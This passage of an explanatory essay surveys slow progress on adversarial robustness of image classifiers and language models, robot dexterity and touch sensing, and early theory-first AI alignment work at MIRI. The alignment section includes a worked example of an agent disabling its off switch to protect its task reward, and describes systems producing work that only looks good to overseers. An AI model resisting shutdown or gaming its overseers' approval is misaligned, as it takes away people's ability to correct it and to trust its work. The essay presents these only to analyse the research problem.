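3. It moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss and keeps the total change within the limit. It usually does this ten times.
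4. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image.

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the search makes each training step about nine times as expensive.

### Papers, broken defences and scores

Carlini estimated in 2024 that researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, his list of them had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025. The list includes papers on attacks as well as defences.

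Many of the defences did not work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen from leading conferences, even though the inventors had tried attacks designed for their own systems. In *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini (2021) put the resulting accuracy at roughly 0%. He has broken over 30 published defences. The accuracy of one, presented at a top security conference in 2024, rose under its inventors' attack. Carlini changed one character in their code to reverse the direction of the attack, and the accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

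Defences like these typically hide the directions an attack program follows but don't remove the adversarial examples. A reviewer complained that the paper on the thirteen defences had used only known techniques. If those techniques were enough to break the defences, the inventors could have found the flaws themselves. Carlini concluded that the problem was how people tested their work.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, responded by testing everyone's networks with the same set of attacks and excluding designs that mainly hide directions. Their CIFAR-10 results give a more reliable history than the original papers:

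| Year | Best robust accuracy to date | Same network without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| Undefended network | 0% | 94.78% |
| People (rough estimate) | about 90% | – |

The record rose by 22 points from 2018 to 2020 but by only 8 in the next four years. Carlini said that someone extrapolating from the results in 2020 could have expected about 90% by 2024. The 2024 network still ranked first on RobustBench in May 2026.

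The table compares defended networks with an old undefended one, which makes the loss of ordinary accuracy look small. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design and finds accuracy gaps of 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points.

### Better training and generated pictures

Better training methods produced much of the early progress. *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a late-2020 version of RobustBench's ranking, marks which networks used extra images. Among those that did not, the score for one size of network rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 53.08% in 2019 and 56.17% in 2020. The network and the data were the same, so researchers gained these 12 points by improving the training.

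Most of the later progress came from more images. The following results are all for one larger size of network:

| Extra training images | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 57.14% |
| Real photographs | 2020 | 65.87% |
| Pictures from a generative model | 2021 | 66.10% |
| Pictures from a better generative model | 2023 | 70.69% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because Sven Gowal and colleagues published both in the same paper. The last two may also differ in other details of the training. Bartoldson and colleagues later trained a network entirely on generated pictures and reached 71.7%. Their best network used 300 million generated pictures, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

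Of the 30 points gained since 2018, about 12 came from better training, up to 14 from extra images and the other 4 from larger networks and better use of computing power. The generative models this problem needed came from a neighbouring field, where people had developed them to make realistic pictures. But the pictures helped only because robustness researchers already had a training method that could use them.

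### The computing power needed to match people

If scale were the only thing missing, robust accuracy should keep rising as researchers spend more. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They fitted the loss to formulas such as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of pictures and E the loss that would remain however large both became. The fit showed that the previous record holder had been too large for its amount of data. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same computing power on more pictures, did about 1 point better.

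The forecast was that matching people with larger machines would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with an unlimited supply of perfect pictures. That many operations would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 some 3,000 years. The record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so computation would have to increase nearly a billionfold. At the growth rates Cireşan and colleagues gave for computing power per euro, that increase would take 30 to 45 years at constant spending.

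The 10³⁰ figure is very uncertain because the curve is almost flat by then. Two versions of the formula give an unavoidable loss of 0.48 and 0.52 with perfect pictures, and predict losses of 0.53 and 0.56 at 10²⁵ operations. The estimate for the last five powers of ten therefore depends on a difference of about 0.05, hardly larger than the disagreement between the two versions.

Both the curve and the human score level off near 90%. To find out why, three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that their best network had got wrong, and they often got them wrong too. Assuming people would identify all the other images correctly, their average score would be 90.46%. With help from GPT-4's answers, the team judged 727 of the images "invalid", meaning that the attack had removed the object or produced a convincing picture of something else. Without these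 images, the network scores 79.49% and people score 96.46%.

This comparison favours people, because the attack programs were designed to fool the network, not the three viewers. Nobody can run backpropagation through a person's brain to find the picture most likely to fool them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the gap between people and machines as "astonishingly large", but notes that people with little time to look also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples.

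### Cryptography before Shannon

Carlini (2019) compared research on adversarial examples to cryptography before Claude Shannon, and repeated the comparison in 2021. Before Shannon, people judged a cipher mainly by whether anyone had broken it. In 1949 Shannon published a definition of perfect secrecy, under which an eavesdropper who sees the encrypted message learns nothing about which message was sent. He then proved that this requires a key at least as long as the message, so people knew both what they were aiming for and what it would require.

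Carlini gave three reasons for thinking that machine learning was further behind than the cryptography of the 1990s. First, cryptographers aim to limit an attack's chance of success to 2⁻¹²⁸ and consider a cipher broken if it rises to 2⁻¹²⁷, whereas in machine learning a defence that stops half of all attacks counts as good. Second, Carlini presented two altered versions of a picture with the same numerical distortion, apparently to show that such numbers do not capture what people see. Third, networks also do worse on new images that nobody has tampered with.

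The comparison rests mainly on the second reason. Shannon's theory began with a definition, but nobody has a good definition of a change that leaves a picture looking the same. The limit of 8 brightness levels is a convenient substitute, but it fails for the 727 invalid images.

But Carlini has also described a part of cryptography that succeeded without such a theory. In a February 2025 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, he explained that nobody has a general proof that AES, the standard cipher, is secure. Designers attacked earlier ciphers for decades, repaired each weakness and ended up with a cipher that has resisted every attack since. Carlini thought the same approach might work in machine learning, though it would be harder because a network also has to be useful. Theory still helped the designers a little, since they followed Shannon's principles of confusion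 and diffusion. Cryptography's history therefore supports both searching for a theory and working directly on the problem for a long time.

Adversarial robustness also has some theory. With *certified defences*, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the network's answer for a given image. Carlini listed these and adversarial training as the two ideas that had survived. But researchers lack a theory that explains how to make a network as robust as a person.

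Salvatore and colleagues offer the newest candidate explanation. Starting from random noise, they collected images that a network assigned to a category with over 90% confidence, then measured how many independent directions these images vary in. The measure is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance in one direction. Variances of 4, 1 and 1, for example, give 36/18 = 2 dimensions. Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one category had about 10 dimensions by this measure, while the images that an undefended network classified with over 90% confidence had about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072.

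If "cat" fills nearly the whole space of images, every picture of a dog must be close to something the network calls a cat. In a simplified model, the squared distance from a random image to such a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had lower-dimensional categories, although even the best were far from the human figure. This is a correlation, and adversarial training could be changing both robustness and dimension. Neither this explanation nor several earlier ones, including near-linearity and reliance on faint signals like x₂ in the example, has yet led to a network as robust as a person.

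The same study is evidence against the hope that general progress in AI will solve the problem as a by-product. In CLIP, a network trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, categories filled over 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. A string of random letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

### A badly chosen problem

Researchers may also have been trying to solve the wrong problem. Carlini has suggested that the problem they chose was too hard, because it assumes an attacker who knows everything about the network and can alter any pixel. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) advised against concentrating too heavily on small changes, since a real attacker doesn't need to keep a change invisible. For example, someone who wants to get a pirated film past a copyright filter can rotate or visibly distort the picture.

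The human study allows a rough estimate of how much the choice of problem contributes to networks' errors. Invalid images account for 727 of the best network's 2,629 errors, or 28%. Without those images, the network is still 17 points behind people. The benchmark therefore understates how well networks do, but a better one would not eliminate the problem.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blame researchers' methods. They argue that researchers chased high scores without testing rigorously, and so produced defences that later tests showed were flawed. On this view, much of the decade's effort was wasted, and the 13,697 papers represent far less serious work on the problem than one would expect from so many.

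Many researchers have since moved from images to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this has made the work harder in three ways:

1. Success is harder to define. A wrong label is a clear failure, but "harmful" text has no formal definition, and no limit like 8 brightness levels applies to what an attacker may write.
2. Defences are harder to build, partly because attack programs work less well on text than on pixels. People still find stronger attacks than programs do, so developers can't simply generate the worst cases and train on them.
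3. Results are harder to check. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and companies change their models without announcing it.

Rando and colleagues also present the opposing views that the field may only look stuck because it has moved from toy problems to real ones, and that newer models seem harder to attack. They reply that making typical attacks fail is different from withstanding the worst one. Carlini thinks text might turn out easier to defend than images, since it gives an attacker far fewer options than a million continuous pixel values do. But he said he could tell within two days whether an image defence works, and doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model. Rando and colleagues recommend returning to narrow, well-defined problems, arguing that a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving vague ones.

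### From slow progress to a missing idea

A decade of slow progress is only weak evidence that some distant idea is missing. Progress would also be slow if researchers lacked computing power, tested their defences badly or aimed at a score that nobody can reach, and there is evidence for each of these. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a problem like this had a 95% chance of staying open for ten years if an idea were missing and a 75% chance if the cause were something else. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability of a missing idea only from 50% to 56%. Image recognition also stayed unsolved for decades, mainly because researchers lacked data and fast machines.

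The scaling study is better evidence because it estimates what would happen if researchers had more of everything they already use. If its curves hold, present methods can't match people with any realistic amount of resources, which suggests that a method is missing. The study doesn't show how many steps away that method is, or whether it will come from a general theory, a better network design or a small change to training. Bartoldson and colleagues themselves called for more efficient algorithms and better network designs, which people can look for directly.

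It would also have been hard to say which field to wait for. Image generation has helped more than any other neighbouring field so far, although the comparison with Shannon suggests turning to theory.

People who use these systems may not be able to wait for either. In the 2025 interview, Carlini pointed out that 70% robust accuracy means about one in four of an attacker's attempts will probably work. His median forecast was that models would stay roughly as vulnerable as they were, and engineers would have to build systems that remain safe when the model makes a mistake.

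## Robot dexterity and the sense of touch

Robot dexterity is a machine's ability to handle everyday objects as well as people do with their hands. Rich Walker, whose British company Shadow Robot has built artificial hands for decades, told Smith in *Handle with care* that nobody can define dexterity very well. Researchers also have no agreed score for it, while those who study adversarial examples have one, though it is flawed. A household task illustrates dexterity better than any definition so far.

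### Finding a key and unlocking a door

Suppose someone comes home in the dark, feels for a key in a coat pocket and unlocks the front door.

| Step | What the hand must sense | What it must control |
|---|---|---|
| Find the key among coins and tissues | Shape, hardness and texture | Light, searching finger movements |
| Pull it out | Whether it is slipping | How hard to grip |
| Point it at the lock | How it lies between the fingers | Several fingers moving together |
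| Push it in | Contact with the edge of the slot, and any sideways force | Position to about a millimetre |
| Turn it | Resistance | Twisting force |

Cameras are little help with most of this. Zaki Hussein of the start-up Touchlab pointed out to Smith that a hand blocks the camera's view at the very moment it grasps something. (Walker and Hussein both sell touch technology.)

People have long tried to build machines with such skills. By 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student of Claude Shannon's at MIT, had a computer-controlled arm and hand that stacked blocks. In the mid-1960s engineers developed the parallel-jaw gripper, which has two fingers that move together and apart. It is still the most common robot hand.

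In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. The usual explanation is that animals evolved the ability to move and grasp over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so the older skills feel effortless and people underestimate how hard they are.

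Evolution can't be the whole explanation, because recognising objects by sight is also an ancient skill, and computers learned it once they had ImageNet and fast enough processors. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, argues instead that the paradox is largely due to scarce data. The web is full of text and captioned pictures, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how to do it and nobody knows how to put it into words.

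### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, whose robots include the Roomba vacuum cleaner, accepts that data is missing but thinks most companies are collecting the wrong kind. Brooks (2025), in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, criticised the humanoid robot makers Tesla and Figure for planning to teach dexterity with videos of people at work. The companies hope to repeat the success of learning from large collections of speech, pictures and text. Brooks replied that in all three cases engineers already had a mature way of capturing the right signal:

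1. For speech, telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a distant listener needs. Recognition programs typically cut a recording into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and split each piece into frequency bands before any learning starts.
2. For images, cameras had long recorded scenes in a form that people could view elsewhere.
3. For text, writing had already turned language into symbols. Language models receive it as tokens, which are words or parts of words.

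People developed technologies so that others could hear, see or read something at another place and time. No such technology exists for touch, so nobody can record what a hand feels while it turns a key and play the sensation back to someone else.

Brooks made a related point in 2019, in a reply to Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson". He objected that image recognition relied on convolution, which people had designed. His argument that successful learning relies on such built-in structure has held up less well than his point about recording. Some later speech systems learn from the raw sound wave, and some image networks don't use convolution, but they all still need a microphone or a camera to record their data.

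He cites physiological evidence on the human hand. The hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Biologists have found fifteen families of neurons involved in touch, including some that detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other sensors measure how far a muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

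A demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden shows how much touch matters. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. But she did light the match, and could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. She had also learned the skill with touch and then suddenly lost the feeling in her fingertips, whereas a robot could learn without touch from the beginning.

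One of Brooks's readers raised the harder case of a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and holds a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that a machine with no sense of touch couldn't pull the right object out of a bag it can't see into. His reply is fair if the aim is to match a factory worker or a nurse, but it leaves open that a robot without touch might still be useful.

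Brooks forecast that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He expects there to be plenty of machines called humanoids within fifteen years, but he thinks many will have wheels, with grippers or suction cups as hands. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he recalls investors asking why it bothers if humanoids will soon do the same work.

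### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

The rival programme is to train one large model on as many examples of physical work as possible, then adapt it to particular tasks. The examples come mainly from *teleoperation*, video and simulation. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. The videos show people doing tasks with their own hands. In simulation, a virtual robot can practise far faster than a real one could. In 2019 OpenAI used about 13,000 years of simulated practice to teach a Shadow Robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube.

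Most such systems are *vision-language-action models*. Developers start with a network that already connects pictures and text, then train it to produce movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe Physical Intelligence's version, which has about 5 billion parameters. It works as follows:

1. The network receives images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "peel vegetables". It can also receive a smaller instruction for the next step, such as "pick up the peeler".
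2. A separate image model can draw what the scene should look like a few seconds later. This shows details that are hard to put into words, such as how to grasp a handle.
3. A smaller part of the network, the action expert, starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into 50 successive movement commands.
4. On most of the robots, 50 commands last one second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 and then switches to a newer plan.

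Step 3 uses random numbers because a task often has several good solutions. If some demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and others on the right, a network that learns the average will knock the cup over. Starting from different random numbers lets the network settle on one side or the other.

Let *A* be a demonstrated movement and ε a set of random numbers. During training, the network sees the mixture

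x = (1 − τ)A + τε,

where τ lies between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the difference ε − A. Suppose a joint should turn to 20° and the random starting value is 70°. The difference is 50°, and removing a fifth of it in each round gives 60°, 50°, 40°, 30° and finally 20°. On a real task nobody supplies the 20°, so the network has to estimate the difference from the images and the instruction.

This list does not include touch. If a key slips while the robot is carrying out 25 commands, the network can't respond until the next plan, up to half a second later. A dropped key falls about 1.2 metres in half a second.

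### Results from 2025 and 2026

Brooks's essay cites 15 challenge tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson thought any eight-year-old could do, including using a key and peeling an orange. Holson expected robots to need years. Scientific American reports that a Physical Intelligence robot completed 11 of the tasks within months. The company had adapted its model to each task, usually with under nine hours of new data.

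The robot was unreliable, with an average success rate of 52%. Two of the hardest tasks were physically impossible for it because, for example, its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. Still, Holson had estimated that robots trained from demonstrations were precise only to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is too imprecise to get a key into a lock. Brooks had endorsed this criticism, so the result counts against him on a point of detail.

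For comparison, Physical Intelligence adapted an ordinary vision-language model to the same tasks without the earlier training on robot data, and it never succeeded. Roboticists could start from work in the neighbouring field of language models, but they had to collect the robot data themselves.

Those tests used tasks the robot had trained for. In April 2026 Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. It followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than the company's earlier models. It also folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which the training data contained no laundry folding. It did as well as expert operators on their first attempts at steering that robot, which is a lower standard than folding a shirt by hand. All the robots had parallel-jaw grippers.

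Generalist AI has put more emphasis on the amount of data. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that more general training raised success rates on real robots, even when each model had only 5.6 hours of data for its task. GEN-0's successor, GEN-1, learned from half a million hours of real-world data. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) puts its success rate at 99%. But the company told The Robot Report that some tasks need a success rate above 99% to be useful. A job with ten steps that each work 99% of the time succeeds only about 90% of the time.

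*T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of Brooks's argument so far. The team used two robot hands with touch sensors in the fingers and chose twelve tasks that depend on contact, such as opening a lock, moving an egg and screwing in a light bulb. Training had three stages: 22,889 hours of first-person video from people, 100 hours of teleoperation with touch recordings, and about 100 demonstrations of each task. One part of the network plans movements from the cameras, and a second part, which runs four times as often, uses touch to correct the plan.

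T-Rex averaged 65%, against 35% for the best rival, which had learned from a large collection of human video but had no touch readings. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, and the objects changed position between trials but the setting was not new. Niu and colleagues then removed parts of the system and repeated six of the tasks:

| Version of the system | Average score | Opening a lock |
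|---|---|---|
| Neither human video nor the 100 hours of robot data | 18% | 6% |
| Robot data only | 34% | 10% |
| Human video only | 45% | 22% |
| Both | 65% | 47% |
| Both, but without touch readings | 42% | 23% |

The results give both sides some support. Touch added 23 points on average and doubled the score on the lock, as Brooks would expect. But human video added 31 points, so the robot learned a great deal about using its hands from video that contained no touch data. With only 16 trials per task, the figures for single tasks are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain the differences between the averages.

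### A gap of 100,000 years

Even companies that want only video and movement data have far less of it than language models have text. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that today's vision-language models are trained on about 100,000 years of data. According to NYU, where he gave the talk, that is the time it would take to go through the words and pictures. Someone reading 240 words a minute without a break would read about 13 trillion words in that time.

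Robot data has grown quickly from almost nothing. In IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Karl Pertsch, who helped 21 institutions pool their recordings around 2023, says the largest research datasets then held a few tens of hours and the pooled collection held about 2,000. GEN-1's half a million hours are about 250 times as many, but that is still only 57 years of recordings.

Money could close much of the gap. Recording 100,000 years, or about 877 million hours, would cost roughly $17.5 billion at an assumed $20 an hour. That is less than the roughly $20 billion valuation Physical Intelligence was discussing in October 2026, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026).

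Ken Goldberg, who is also chief scientist of the robotics company Ambi Robotics, proposes collecting the data from robots as they do commercial work. Engineers would combine conventional programming with AI to build machines good enough for businesses to buy. The machines would record data as they worked, the data would improve them, and more businesses would buy them. He calls this a "data flywheel". The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to rely on such engineering or on collecting more training data. Goldberg's plan combines the two, since sales of the engineered robots would fund the data collection.

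So far, working robots are adding data slowly. Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* reports more than 65,000 hours of real-world operation, or about seven and a half years. Collecting 100,000 years of data within a decade would take 10,000 robots running day and night. Much of that data would be repetitive, since a robot that lifts boxes all year learns little about handling keys. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offers the company's models to other firms, which can train them on data from their own robots. That might add variety, but Dina reports that the company has no revenue and says real-world applications "are not easy".

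The size of the gap may also matter less than it seems. Nobody knows how many hours of movement are worth an hour of reading, and robot models already start with what a vision-language model has learned. Hours of robot practice also vary in value. OpenAI used 13,000 simulated years of practice on one toy, while Physical Intelligence needed under nine hours of new data for most of its tasks.

### Sensors, data or ideas

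The main dispute is over which data robots need. Physical Intelligence and Generalist AI are betting on more recordings of the kind they already have. Brooks wants recordings of touch and force, so in his view the data is scarce partly because the sensors needed to record it are scarce.

Touch recordings are becoming less scarce. In January 2026, CGTN described a 1,000-hour collection as one of the largest open ones of its kind. By September, a team from Fudan University and the company NeoteAI had more than 30,000 hours of recordings combining vision and touch, according to KultureGeek's *Robotique : l'intelligence tactile pourrait donner aux robots un véritable sens du toucher*.

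The sensors themselves are a harder problem because touch sensors, unlike cameras, don't all measure the same thing. EE World's *How is the sense of touch being integrated into humanoid robots?* lists skins that map pressure, pads with a tiny camera that watches the surface move, and devices that measure the total force and twist at a joint. Readings also drift as the sensors wear. A team at Tsinghua University has combined 3,000 hours of data from 21 types of sensor to find a common way of representing touch, which is a first step towards the recording technology that Brooks says is missing. Niu and colleagues also name hardware as a bottleneck, because their robot's palms lacked dense sensors.

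Ideas matter too, because a robot can have touch readings and use them badly. When Niu and colleagues simply added touch to an earlier Physical Intelligence model, its average score on the twelve tasks fell from 17% to 6%. Infobae's *El “touch dreaming”, la técnica de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch got 30% more successes by training a humanoid to predict what it would feel than by feeding it raw touch data. Brooks had argued that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, and T-Rex has a fairly similar division between a planner and a faster corrector.

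But these ideas don't look far removed from what was already known. Roboticists found them within months while working directly on dexterity, and each made a modest difference. Removing T-Rex's faster corrections lowered performance by 5 points, and simplifying how it encodes touch lowered it by 7, compared with 23 for removing touch altogether. More of the existing kinds of data may well be enough for jobs that a gripper can do in plain sight, but for finding a key in a pocket, the shortage of good touch sensors and recordings is probably the larger obstacle.

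To test the two views, researchers could train the same robot hand with and without touch on the same tasks, then repeat the comparison with ten and a hundred times as much data. If the 23-point gap shrank towards zero, Brooks would be wrong about touch. If the version without touch stopped improving well short of human performance while the version with touch kept improving, the companies relying on video would be wrong. If both levelled off, even with sensors as rich as a human hand's, that would suggest a missing idea.

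His forecast fails if a company makes a profit from humanoids with even minimal dexterity before September 2035. Agility already reports more than $300 million in orders for its humanoid, but orders don't show that it makes a profit, and lifting heavy loads in a warehouse takes much less dexterity than using a key.

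## The alignment of highly capable AI and the case for theory first

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. As with robot dexterity, researchers have no agreed score for it, and nobody knows how many inferential steps remain. But the consequences of failure could be far worse. While machine translation stayed unsolved, governments went on paying translators. If companies build very capable systems before anyone can align them, those systems could do irreversible damage. Some researchers concluded that theory had to come first. Others replied that people could learn little about aligning such systems until they had something similar to study.

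### Why greater capability makes alignment harder

Developers often train a system to produce work its overseers approve of. Approval is a good guide to quality as long as the overseers can judge the work. Once the system knows more than they do, they may approve work that only looks good, and training then rewards it as much as good work.

A capable system may also find methods that nobody considered. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of an evolutionary program that had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program used the circuit board's tracks as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this trick in a simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant.

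Such a system could also have a reason to resist correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 0, and there is a 20% chance that someone will press its off switch. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If disabling the switch reduces the value of finishing by 1, disabling it has an expected value of 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it. If its designers set the value of shutdown at 12 instead, the agent would press the switch itself. If they set both values at 10, it would leave the switch alone but have no reason to repair a broken one. Soares and Fallenstein listed a method that makes an agent indifferent to shutdown in this way as only a partial solution.

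### Rocketry before Newton

Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote their research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced it that December under an earlier title. Soares and Fallenstein argued that designing an aligned system requires theoretical knowledge beyond what is needed to design a misaligned one, and that ordinary AI research might not produce that knowledge.

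Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to list every possible move and reply as a branching tree, then work backwards from the ends of the game. No computer can build the whole tree, but programmers who know about it can say what their shortcuts are meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of what a highly capable agent ought to do. They admitted that in many fields the application had come before the theory, and asked for theory first only where mistakes could kill people.

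Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, made the argument in a fictional dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018). In its world, engineers have aircraft but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's mechanics. One character assumes that a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing the aircraft at it and steering along the way. The other works on the strange problem of how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever.

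The cannonball problem is useful because it isolates the missing idea. On an Earth without air, a ball fired horizontally falls about 4.9 metres in the first second. If it travels at about 7.9 kilometres a second, the Earth's surface curves away by the same distance in that time, so the ball gets no closer to the ground. Nobody would use a cannon to reach the Moon, but someone who can't solve this problem doesn't understand orbits well enough to plan the trip.

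The dialogue also addresses the most obvious objection, that people can correct mistakes as they go. The researcher worries that steering fins will stop working at high altitude. The corresponding worry in AI is that methods for correcting weak systems will fail on strong ones. The analogy makes this worry easier to understand but provides no evidence for it, since Yudkowsky decided how his fictional atmosphere works.

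Real rocketry also needed much more than Newtonian mechanics. *An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy* points out that engineers had to find fuels that were powerful but didn't explode on the launch pad, and materials that could survive extreme heat. Titanium, for example, was a laboratory curiosity until the 1930s. In 1800 nobody could have named all these requirements, and it would have been a mistake to criticize a chemist for not working directly on reaching the Moon. This version of the analogy supports work in adjacent fields in general, whereas Yudkowsky's supports work on one kind of theory.

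### Reasoning about facts nobody has computed

One concept that MIRI thought was missing concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory deals well with uncertainty about a coin tossed out of sight. But suppose a person knows exactly what a program computes but hasn't had time to run it. Their uncertainty about the output is called *logical uncertainty*, and more thinking could resolve it without any new observation. Any agent that thinks about the consequences of a plan has it, because no agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows.

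The standard rules of probability fail for mathematical claims that a reasoner hasn't yet checked. If A implies B, the rules require B to be at least as probable as A. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A perfect reasoner would then have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated it.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a partial solution based on a market:

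1. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
2. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the share's price. A probability of 30% means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents.
3. A slow process proves theorems one after another, which gradually settles what the shares are worth.
4. The reasoner passes the test if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. "Efficient" means that the time needed to compute the trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

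Suppose the reasoner gives 60% to "this program outputs 0" and 60% to "this program outputs 1". A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and will have to pay out at most $1, since the statements can't both be true. If the reasoner keeps making such mistakes, the trader's profits grow without limit. To pass the test, the reasoner must learn that the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, even before anyone runs the program.

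The same test applies to the digits of π. If the reasoner always prices a share in "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader who sells one share for each of many distant digits will pay out $1 about one time in ten and gain 20 cents a share on average. The price has to settle near 10 cents, assuming no efficient method can predict the digits better than chance.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can pass this test and that passing it implies many other desirable properties. For example, an algorithm that passes learns to hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without falling into paradox. This was real progress on a concept that people had discussed since at least 1950.

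However, logical induction gave engineers nothing to build. The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to direct its computation toward particular questions. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and the paper calls the result "ultimately impractical". Soares and Fallenstein would not have minded, since Shannon's full game tree is impractical too. But programmers soon wrote chess programs that approximated Shannon's tree, while the language models of 2026 came from training on text and feedback and did not draw on logical induction in any comparable way.

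### What MIRI later said of its progress

In 2017 MIRI began a second, more engineering-focused programme. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) said that the programme sought entirely new foundations for machine learning, designed to be transparent from the start. He thought a system built on the principles of the time would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made it much more robust. He called the aim *deconfusion*, becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. The best mathematicians of 1700, for example, were confused about infinity in ways that a good student today is not.

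Soares wrote that nobody involved expected this research to die soon. According to MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), the work had made less concrete progress than expected, and MIRI was scaling it back. The newsletter also quoted Soares's judgement that the programme had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Outsiders can't learn much from this failure because MIRI kept most of the technical details secret.

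By January 2024, MIRI (2024) had made policy and public communication a higher priority than research. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood the subject far better. In December 2024, it wrote that alignment research had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster.

Soares and Yudkowsky went further. They thought people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and then leave technical alignment to their smarter successors, rather than attempt it at their present level of intelligence. This is about the strongest form of the advice to work on an adjacent field, and it only works if the rest of the world stops building more capable AI in the meantime.

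MIRI's failure is weak evidence that theory can't succeed. One person who replied to the strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original line of attack, many of them with similar assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, because they shared the wrong idea of space and time. Progress came suddenly once Einstein dropped that idea. This is a fair reason to want more theorists with different backgrounds, though it gives little indication of how long they would need. Einstein also had decades of failed ether experiments to explain, while researchers in 2014 had no highly capable AI to observe.

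### Prosaic alignment and learning from feedback

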